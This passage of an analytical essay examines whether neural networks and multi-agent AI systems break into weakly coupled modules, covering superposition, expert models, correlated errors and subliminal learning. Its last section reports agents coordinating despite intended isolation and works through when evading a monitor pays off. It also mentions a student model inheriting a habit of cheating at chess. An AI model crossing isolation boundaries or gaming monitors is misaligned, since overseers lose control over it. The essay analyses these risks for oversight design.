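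In another test, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels. The network could have reused its later layers for every task, but it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. Whether a network forms separate parts may therefore depend partly on its spare capacity. This matters for language models, which have to store very many facts and skills.

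### Superposition

A feature is something a network represents, such as the presence of a French word. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if the features are rare enough, though they then interfere with one another. The paper calls this superposition. In one of its examples, a network stores five features in two dimensions.

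A simple example shows why rare activity differs from weak coupling. Suppose the network represents features A, B, C, D and E as five arrows in a plane, each 72 degrees from the next. To read a feature, it measures how far the current state points along that feature's arrow, subtracts 0.31 and replaces any negative result with zero.

If only A is active, it reads 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 after the subtraction. Its neighbours B and E each read 0.31 before the subtraction, so they correctly end at zero, as do C and D. But if A and C are active together, they almost cancel each other, and each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 before the subtraction and zero after it. Feature B, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each and reads 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31 after the subtraction. The output therefore shows only B, which is absent, instead of A and C.

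If A and C are each active on one input in a hundred, independently of each other, they occur together on one input in 10,000. They therefore seem almost uncoupled on average, but when both occur, each completely hides the other. An attacker who can choose the input could cause this deliberately, and the paper reports a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail.

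### Looking for parts among the parameters

Superposition encouraged researchers to look for parts that don't coincide with neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers and splits it into components that add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

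A network may use neurons in several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue, but one component could contain the whole fact. Deleting that component should then leave the network's output unchanged on inputs that don't use the fact. Braun and colleagues recovered the known parts of three toy networks in this way.

Braun and colleagues kept the most important components for each input and removed all the others at once. This deletion test can miss components that cancel out. For example, two supposedly unused components might add 5 and −5 to an answer's score. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the score by five. Later versions made the test stricter.

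*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead removes unused components by random amounts, so every combination has some chance of being tried. But even 20 components that are either on or off have more than a million combinations, and random trials may never reach the most damaging one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging combination and train the components to withstand it.

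They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They could interpret most of the resulting pieces. Those in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, so treating each head as a module would have split them. The researchers also rewrote by hand part of the model's procedure for predicting emotions, and the change had predictable effects.

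This method comes closer to measuring coupling than clustering the weights does, because it tests what happens when parts are missing. But the test applies only to components that the network isn't using on a given input, and those in use may still interact strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues trace these interactions for particular behaviours, such as choosing a gendered pronoun or closing a bracket, but this doesn't show that the components form groups with few links between them.

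They describe a network as modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Near-decomposability requires more, because parts that work at different times can still be strongly coupled when they do work together. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) follows the same approach but cautions that ablations are "not truly causal", because other parts of the model interact with whatever the researcher removes.

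### Readable neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are good units after all. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, rejected superposition as the explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped find an early example, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. A re-examination found that no later neuron used that combination of neurons to recover the car feature.

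Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. In retrained image networks, a shortage of neurons led each neuron to cover a broader concept, such as all cars instead of one type of car. The shortage didn't force unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

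If this is right, the damaging overlap in the five-arrow example may be rare in practice. But that would remove only one source of coupling, since a neuron with one clear function can still strongly affect thousands of others.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They used these links to describe what each neuron does. Given one of these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the neurons divide into weakly linked groups.

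They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised part of the model, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Few neurons there seem to matter much for any one token. But they switched off the weak activations together, so the result doesn't rule out pairs whose effects cancel, and it doesn't measure how strongly the remaining neurons affect one another.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number of possible pairs among those neurons therefore rose about 400-fold, from 98 million to 41 billion. Most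 of these pairs may hardly interact, but someone who wants to show that the groups are nearly independent has far more to check.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

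A neuron's contribution can be easy to interpret even when the neuron serves unrelated purposes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A developer who removed this neuron to make the model less useful to hackers would also interfere with its answers about the Bible.

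The interference might be slight, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can read a fact spread among them but can't remove it by deleting one neuron. The experiment measures how interventions change the model's answers, so it provides less evidence about whether the neurons behind one fact are separate from those behind another.

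### Parts that compensate for one another

Ablation can also make a part look unimportant when another part takes over from it. Suppose a model gives the right answer with these probabilities:

| | Part B on | Part B off |
|---|---|---|
| **Part A on** | 90% | 87% |
| **Part A off** | 88% | 20% |

Removing A lowers performance by two percentage points, and removing B lowers it by three. If the parts were independent, removing both would lower it by about five points, but the actual drop is 70. A researcher who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

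Wang, Variengien and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name. When the researchers switched those heads off, other heads that had contributed little began to copy it.

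McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported similar behaviour in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, later layers compensated for part of the loss. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, which would have trained it to work with parts missing.

This compensation is a form of coupling, because switching off one part changes what another does. But McGrath and colleagues also found that removing one layer affected only a few later layers, and they described the layers as relatively loosely coupled. This is some of the most direct evidence for the sixth premise, since they changed one part and measured the others. However, the evidence covers whole layers during one kind of task, and a developer wouldn't normally want to replace a layer.

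In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation to a simpler cause, the rescaling of the residual stream. In the earlier three-number example, deleting the part that wrote 12 raises the other two values from 0.23 and 0.31 back to 0.6 and 0.8. Later parts may then produce a stronger answer even though no other part has taken over the deleted part's job. They also found that compensation was imperfect and varied a lot between inputs, so a developer can't rely on it as a backup.

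### Training a network to have modules

If ordinary training doesn't produce convenient modules, developers can try to impose them. Filan and colleagues did this by giving each neuron one of ten random labels before training and strengthening the weights between neurons with the same label. In small networks that recognise digits, this reduced the share of weight between clusters, measured after pruning, from 74% to 48%, and accuracy hardly changed. The method had little effect on convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

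They also penalised weights between clusters throughout training. In very small pruned networks, this reduced the crossing share from 59% to 46%, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Both methods made the weights more clustered, but neither experiment tested whether a cluster could be removed or replaced.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of connections much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which nearly all weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few links. They looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models with similar prediction error.

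This method limits the number of links without choosing groups in advance, as the connection cost did in Clune and colleagues' experiments. The small circuits are much easier to follow, but a few strong links can still make a task depend on parts all over the network. The models also needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the method is impractical for the largest systems unless it becomes far more efficient.

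#### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models already contain named modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP block in a layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts. A small router sends each token to a few of them, so the model can store a lot of information while using only some of its parameters, and therefore less computation, on each token. The name "expert" suggests that one might handle medicine and another law.

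In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues examined a model with eight experts per layer and found no obvious division of work by topic. The router's choices were more closely related to features of the text. For example, it often sent the indentation in code to the same experts. In *OLMoE* (2024), Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues found clearer specialisation by subject and vocabulary in a model with 64 smaller experts per layer. How much experts specialise therefore depends on the model's design.

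The router can also make the neurons inside an expert look more specialised than they are. In two models, inneratom-ai measured how selective these neurons were on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

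Even experts that never process the same token can affect one another. One expert can add its result to the residual stream of an earlier token, an attention head in the next layer can copy that result to a later token, and a different expert can then take it as input. Separate parameters and rare joint use are therefore not enough to make experts weakly coupled.

#### Experts that developers train separately

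*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model designed to let organisations contribute without sharing their data. Each organisation trains its own expert alongside a frozen copy of a public model, which keeps the experts compatible although their owners never train them together. The developers then combine the experts, and anyone running the model can leave some of them out.

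The combined model scored on average 41% better, in relative terms, than the public model alone. It also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so separate training did not reduce performance in this comparison. Removing the expert trained on news lowered performance on a news task but hardly changed it on unrelated ones.

FlexOlmo is strong evidence that developers can build removable parts, called experts, into a large network. But the experts all depend on the same public model, which nobody can remove, and they are separate because their owners trained them on separate data. The experiment tests removal on a limited set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether a combination of experts could have an ability that none has alone.

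#### Knowledge in removable parameters

Developers may also want to remove one subject from a model trained as a whole, but this often fails. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer contains it.

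In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues instead reserved a set of parameters for the knowledge from the start. When their model trained on text about the chosen subject, only those parameters could change. After training, they deleted the reserved parameters. They used this method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and one language from a bilingual model.

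Leaving the dangerous text out of the training data, the obvious alternative, requires finding all of it. When some of the labels were wrong, the reserved parameters gave a better balance than leaving text out did between removing knowledge of the subject and keeping everything else. Restoring the removed knowledge also took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

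The method still depends on someone deciding where the subject ends. Biology shares facts with medicine and chemistry, so any boundary will cut some useful links or leave some unwanted knowledge behind. A developer also has to choose the subject before training, so the method doesn't help with a dangerous ability that nobody expected.

### Understanding a network piece by piece

Simon thought people find nearly decomposable systems easier to understand because they can ignore most of the interactions. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons needed for one token form 41 billion pairs. If they divided into 286 nearly independent groups of 1,000, there would be about 143 million pairs of neurons inside the groups and only 41,000 pairs of groups. That is still far too much for a person to read, but automated researchers could examine it much more easily. Without such groups, even a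 correct description of every neuron would leave most of the possible interactions unexplained.

The interpretability teams at two large AI companies have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

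Lindsey's other reasons are practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and several incidents of harmful behaviour have needed investigation. The change of priorities is therefore only weak evidence about coupling. A network whose parts all interact strongly would be hard to explain completely, but so would a nearly decomposable one with enough parts.

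## Unintended dependence between separate modules

The last of the seven premises is that the boundaries between modules stay where the designer put them. A diagram of an agent team shows only the messages its designer planned, so two agents with no arrow between them can still depend on each other. They may run related models, they may share a resource that either can change, or training may create a channel between them that nobody planned.

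### Three voters that share their mistakes

Common-cause dependence is correlation between modules that comes from a shared origin and not from messages between them. Suppose three agents each answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. They never communicate, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time:

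$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Now suppose that 5% of the questions fool all three agents, and that their errors are independent on the rest. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall if its error rate on the other questions is *q* = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time:

$$0.05 + 0.95\,\left[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\right] = 0.058$$

Adding voters helps much less in this case:

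| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 5% of questions fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding more voters cannot bring the last column below 5%. An engineer who tests each agent separately will measure the same 10% in both cases, so she has to check whether the agents fail on the same questions.

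*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated votes are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. When *ρ* is 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only 3.3. In the example above *ρ* is 0.47, so no number of voters can be equivalent to more than about 2.1 independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which would imply a correlation of almost 0.7. The formula is only a rough guide to voting, because how often the majority is wrong also depends on how the errors cluster.

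One simple remedy is to tell each copy of a model to approach the problem differently. *Model Capability Dominates* describes trying this in a mathematics competition and concludes that it doesn't work. Voting among copies of one model did work in the million-move Hanoi puzzle, but each step there had a single, fairly easy answer.

### Programs by people who never compared notes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

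Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight versions failed. Given how often each version failed, we would expect only about 126 such tests if the versions had failed independently.

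Students at both universities made the shared mistakes. In one case, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people get the same parts wrong. If so, the task itself is partly the common cause, and recruiting a more varied group of programmers won't remove it. They also warned that their results came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it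 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, did a similar experiment with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. They compared how many failures two programs shared with the number expected by chance. For example, if each program fails 6 of 30 tests, the expected number is 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, this rose to 72%.

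In a voting simulation, a majority of five programs passed every test for their problem 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a single program. The gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from one model. Using different programming languages or prompts made much less difference than using different models.

### Agreement on wrong answers

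Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used the published results of two leaderboards, and also estimated what goes with higher agreement:

| | Hugging Face (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
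| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Helm, how much two models' mistakes overlapped depended far more on the models' accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more. Models can also be related in ways a customer doesn't know about. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

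Shared mistakes are a problem when one model reviews another, because the reviewer will mark them as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own.

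Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since models with little else in common can choose the same wrong option when it looks plausible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Part of the shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones.

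### How far mixing models helps

The obvious remedy is to use models from several companies, which nearly doubled the benefit of voting in the programming experiment, from 24% to 44% of the benefit expected from independent models. Elsewhere the benefit depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models across repeated runs of four tasks. The scores had little or negative correlation on three tasks, but were positively correlated on the fourth, with coefficients from 0.38 to 0.50.

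Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family were more similar to those of a larger judge from Alibaba's Qwen family than a smaller Qwen model's were. When a second model audited the judge, the audit helped most, by 10 percentage points, when the two models' errors overlapped least, and helped least, by 3 points, when they overlapped most. The study compared only six arrangements, but its results suggest choosing an auditor by measuring how much its errors overlap with the judge's.

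*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) explores a way to predict overlap without testing every pair of models on the task itself. The researchers collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and compressed them with ordinary file-compression software. If two models' texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of wording and order. After adjusting for character frequency, the researchers compared this measure with shared mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. Shared mistakes exceeded chance by an average of 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the excess, but the study shows only a correlation, and even the least similar pairs failed together more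 often than chance predicts.

Mixing models can also make results worse when they discuss their answers before voting. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) combined small models from two families in teams of ten. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team using only the better model. On hard knowledge questions, agents abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Discussion can lead models to agree on the same mistake, even though they may have started with different ones.

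### Conversations that stay close together

Models may resemble one another in what they write about as well as in their mistakes. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no assigned task. The copies kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from the opening text. The researchers measured this with embeddings, which represent passages with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. In discussions of six questions from Reddit, the average distance from the opening text was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for models.

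Thirteen remedies failed to restore diversity reliably. One was to combine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Microsoft in the same conversation. Another was to train a model to produce more varied text, but that model's conversations differed mainly because each repeated different nonsense.

Much of this narrowing isn't common-cause dependence. Models in a conversation read one another's words, and a single model talking to itself levelled off in the same way. The comparison between separate conversations is more relevant, because agents in different conversations exchanged no messages and still stayed fairly close in meaning. But they started with the same instructions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) re-examined an earlier claim that language models all write alike and found that much of the measured similarity came from answering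 the same prompt, although some remained after accounting for the shared prompt.

In Tieman and Markou's data, the similarity in meaning between two models' answers did not by itself predict how often they made the same mistakes. Semantic collapse is a good reason to doubt that ten agents will produce ten different research ideas, but it is weak evidence that they will all approve the same bad code.

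### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Developers often train one model on text another has produced. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can transfer traits the text doesn't mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

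In the original experiments, this occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two networks start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

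Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights make the effect much stronger but aren't necessary. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how many students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than every comparison student, and by how much the typical one of these rose:

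| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Other researchers have found the effect fragile. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the network, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared if the student's instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of their much smaller model, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

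The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without the training.

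No one would have noticed the problem by reading the numbers. Even an interface that permits only numbers can pass on a habit of cheating if the receiver is trained on them. This doesn't happen when agents only exchange messages, because their weights stay the same. The risk matters when a developer trains a reviewer on the output of the model it will review, particularly if both started as copies of the same model.

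### Files, repositories and prices

Separate agents can also affect each other through anything that one changes and another reads. Biologists call this stigmergy. An ant leaves a scent trail on its way back from food, and other ants follow the trail without meeting the first ant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as equivalents for AI agents. To represent this dependence in Simon's matrix, an analyst has to include the document or queue as a separate part of the system.

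*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents could coordinate through a shared data store even when they were not told that others used it or instructed to cooperate. The study compared this with giving each agent a private store, to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of being able to keep notes. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description.

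Agents given very little context can still come to depend on each other, because they can keep their history outside that context. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), three agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next, but they could send messages and edit a shared text that gradually decayed. They began to cooperate, developed ways of managing the text, and kept themes going for longer than the decay alone would have allowed.

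Code repositories have tools for detecting some of this interference. Studies such as *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examine how often agents' proposed changes produce merge conflicts, which occur when two changes affect the same lines. But *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that changes can also interfere in syntax, during the build, or in the program's behaviour. Suppose one agent changes a function to return a distance in metres instead of feet, while another writes code in a different file that treats the result as feet. The two changes merge cleanly and the program runs, but its answers are wrong, even though each agent's work was correct when it began.

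A market connects trading agents through a single number, the price. Suppose ten agents will each sell once the price has fallen 3% in a day, and each sale lowers it by another half a percentage point. If bad news causes a 3% fall, all ten sell and the total fall is 8%. If their thresholds are instead 3%, 4%, 5% and so on up to 12%, only the first agent sells, because the resulting 3.5% fall is too small to trigger the next. The agents are connected through the price in both cases, but a common origin makes that connection dangerous because agents built on one model are more likely to react at the same point.

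Reacting alike can also be harmless or useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as more models took part, because they bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high. This depends on the models judging the value correctly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes another result, in which models mispriced an asset together after reading the same misleading commentary. Its own simulations are designed to find the number of agents at which correlated decisions cause a crash.

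### Links that training creates

Unlike the walls of Simon's building, agents change during training in whatever way raises their score, which may include relying more heavily on one another.

Suppose a search agent sends a writing agent four documents, one much more reliable than the others. The agreed format is a list in any order. If a developer trains the two agents together and rewards good final answers, the agents can learn to use the order as a signal. For example, the search agent might learn to put the reliable document third, and the writing agent might learn to trust the third document. Any position would work equally well, as long as both agents use the same one.

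The list still fits the agreed format, so checking the interface reveals no problem. But the modules are no longer interchangeable. If another team goes through the same training and each team settles on a position at random, a search agent from one will match a writing agent from the other only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the writing agent relies on the wrong document. Joint training has improved both teams but made each agent depend on its particular partner.

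Agents built on language models would probably settle on the first position, which is a common convention in human writing. Their shared background makes a swap more likely to work, but also makes shared mistakes more likely. Subtler signals, such as a choice between two synonyms, have no obvious convention and would be harder for a person to notice.

Ziems and colleagues raised accuracy by training the weights of several modules on the system's final results. That gain doesn't show whether the modules still work with other partners. To test this, a developer could train two systems separately, swap one module between them, and measure how far performance falls. Training each module with many different partners should reduce the dependence, because a private signal is useless to a partner that hasn't been trained to use it. This may also give up some of the benefit of training the modules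 together.

### Can better enforcement restore the boundary?

Agents can also open communication channels while they work. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated and coordinated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluation group METR.

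One reply is that enforcement failed, not modular design. On this view, a boundary that agents can cross isn't really a boundary, and engineers should build boundaries that don't depend on the agents' cooperation. Waites makes this argument about a reviewer that has no software function for opening the sources, and in the second Fermat run, each of the thousand agents had its own machine without internet access. Engineers can also repair a gap once they find it, and they can inspect and test a boundary made of ordinary software, which they can't do with a model's intentions.

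The reply is right about known gaps, but large teams search for unknown ones. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way through. With 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 63\%$$

Making the barrier between agents ten times more effective reduces the chance of a breach to about 10%. One breach may connect the whole team if the agent that finds the gap can leave a message for the others. The coupling between agents can then go from zero to strong within a single run.

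Training can make such attempts more common. Suppose an agent completes its task 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with forbidden help, and scores nothing if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a fraction *d* of attempts, getting help raises the average score whenever

$$0.8\,(1-d) > 0.6$$

This is true for any *d* below 25%. If a monitor catches one attempt in five, the agent would therefore do better by crossing the boundary, and training on the score would reinforce the attempts that succeed. Developers can raise the penalty or improve the monitor, but first they need to know how many attempts the monitor misses.

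Stronger isolation between modules also doesn't prevent dependence through messages that the design permits, such as the search agent's ordered list. Removing a shared store eliminates the dependence it creates, but many teams need one, as the Fermat agents apparently did.

Isolating modules does not make their errors independent if they are copies of the same model. Even on machines that cannot communicate, the copies still make the mistakes they learned in their shared training.
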